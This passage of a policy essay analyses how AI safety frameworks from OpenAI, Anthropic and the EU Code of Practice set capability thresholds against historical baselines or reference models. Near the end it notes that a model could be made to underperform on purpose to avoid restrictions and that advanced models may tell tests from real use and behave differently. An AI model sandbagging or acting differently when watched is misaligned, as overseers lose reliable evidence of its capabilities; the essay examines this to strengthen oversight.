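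| OpenAI | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Replacing the world-leading specialists a team would otherwise need to develop novel weapons | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Nobody can change which tools existed in 2021, so a rival's release cannot make these thresholds easier to stay below. The baseline years had also passed before OpenAI and Anthropic published the current wording, so nobody could inflate the baselines in response to it. If ten models each add a little to what novices can do, the comparison with 2021 includes all ten additions.

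However, a baseline can still be uncertain when its date is fixed. OpenAI describes four weeks as a fifth of the 2024 time, which implies about 20 weeks for the speed of progress, but it gives no such figure for its researchers' productivity. Some of those researchers will have left, and those who remain may be out of practice at working without AI or may refuse to do so, as some programmers did in METR's study. If OpenAI has to reconstruct the baseline from memory, it can change the result by changing its estimate, even though the year stays the same.

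The requirements OpenAI ties to these thresholds do not depend on rivals unless it invokes the marginal-risk clause. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is a floor, but OpenAI decides what counts as adequate, subject to its own internal oversight.

OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model reached the Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model because of its hacking abilities. When OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra at the same level in October, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026) still used the definition of Critical from the April 2025 version of the framework.

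Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to choose the right historical comparator. The February 2026 version referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic explained in April that it meant the rate of progress. Doubling productivity is a weaker condition, because twice the research input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

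The July version dropped the fixed years. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models, in the absence of significant AI contributions to research. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend must point to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example of doubling, better algorithms and more computing power together multiply effective computing power by 9 in a normal year. At double the rate, they would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81 in a year, which is two years' normal growth.

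Requiring both comparisons can change whether the threshold is met. Suppose the fastest past rate of progress was a factor of 9 a year. Without AI, progress would now slow to a factor of 3 a year, but AI keeps it at 9. At the slower rate, it would take two years to make one year's progress with AI, so AI has doubled the rate compared with a world without it. But the threshold is not met, because progress is no faster than it was before.

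Anthropic defends this result by saying that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. If AI is only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, the existing trend may well continue. But the company in this example would already depend on AI for half its rate of progress, and if the causes of the slowdown disappeared, progress could accelerate quickly. Anthropic's second test, which does not use historical rates, is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

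Anthropic revised the threshold twice in less than five months and acknowledged that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". Its published explanations make the changes easy to follow, but a company that can rewrite the definition has some control over the comparator even when the historical record is fixed. The board must approve policy changes after consulting the Trust, which limits that control but leaves it within Anthropic's governance.

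OpenAI has since proposed a standard whose comparator would move by design. It wants limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and says these limits could rise as human capabilities grow. If "human capabilities" includes what people can do with AI, each new model could raise the limit for the next. If it means only what people can do without AI, the limit would fall as people lost skills through relying on AI.

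OpenAI also proposes capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Measuring perplexity needs no human comparator. But crossing a threshold would bring restrictions, so a developer would gain by making its model look weaker than it is. An independent evaluator would need to choose the text and check that the developer had not deliberately lowered the model's performance.

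### Reference models in the EU code

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a voluntary way to comply with these duties. It allows them to do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model.

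The chapter normally requires independent outsiders to evaluate a model. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can avoid this by showing that its model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply with the code. A developer who cannot find a qualified evaluator is also exempt. Similarity depends on benchmark results and characteristics such as the model's architecture. Developers usually have enough of this information only about their own models. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers of similarly safe or safer models also do not have to publish summaries of safety documents for those models.

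The comparator here is a particular model, so a rival cannot move it by releasing something more dangerous. The need for detailed information also makes it hard for the developer to use a rival's model as an excuse. But the developer built most of the available reference models and can choose the one that is easiest to match.

The reference model must already comply, so it sets a floor for the new model. That floor is only as good as the original judgement that the risk was acceptable. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks, but that the field lacked clear methods for defining acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a similar rule used by European transport regulators, GAMAB, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Such a rule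 is easier to apply to railways, which have long accident records, than to AI models that have been in use for months.

The inherited floor could also weaken step by step if each new model used the previous one as its reference. Requiring an external evaluation of every reference model would limit this weakening to a single step.

A reference model can also become more dangerous after its approval, as people find better ways to use it. For this reason, OpenAI treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. Unless regulators withdrew the reference when new evidence appeared, a new model could be as safe as its reference while both posed an unacceptable risk.

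Benchmarks may also miss differences between the two models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A new model could therefore match its reference on every benchmark and still behave differently in real use. Independent evaluators might discover this by designing tests the model does not recognise, but the exemption means nobody has to hire them.
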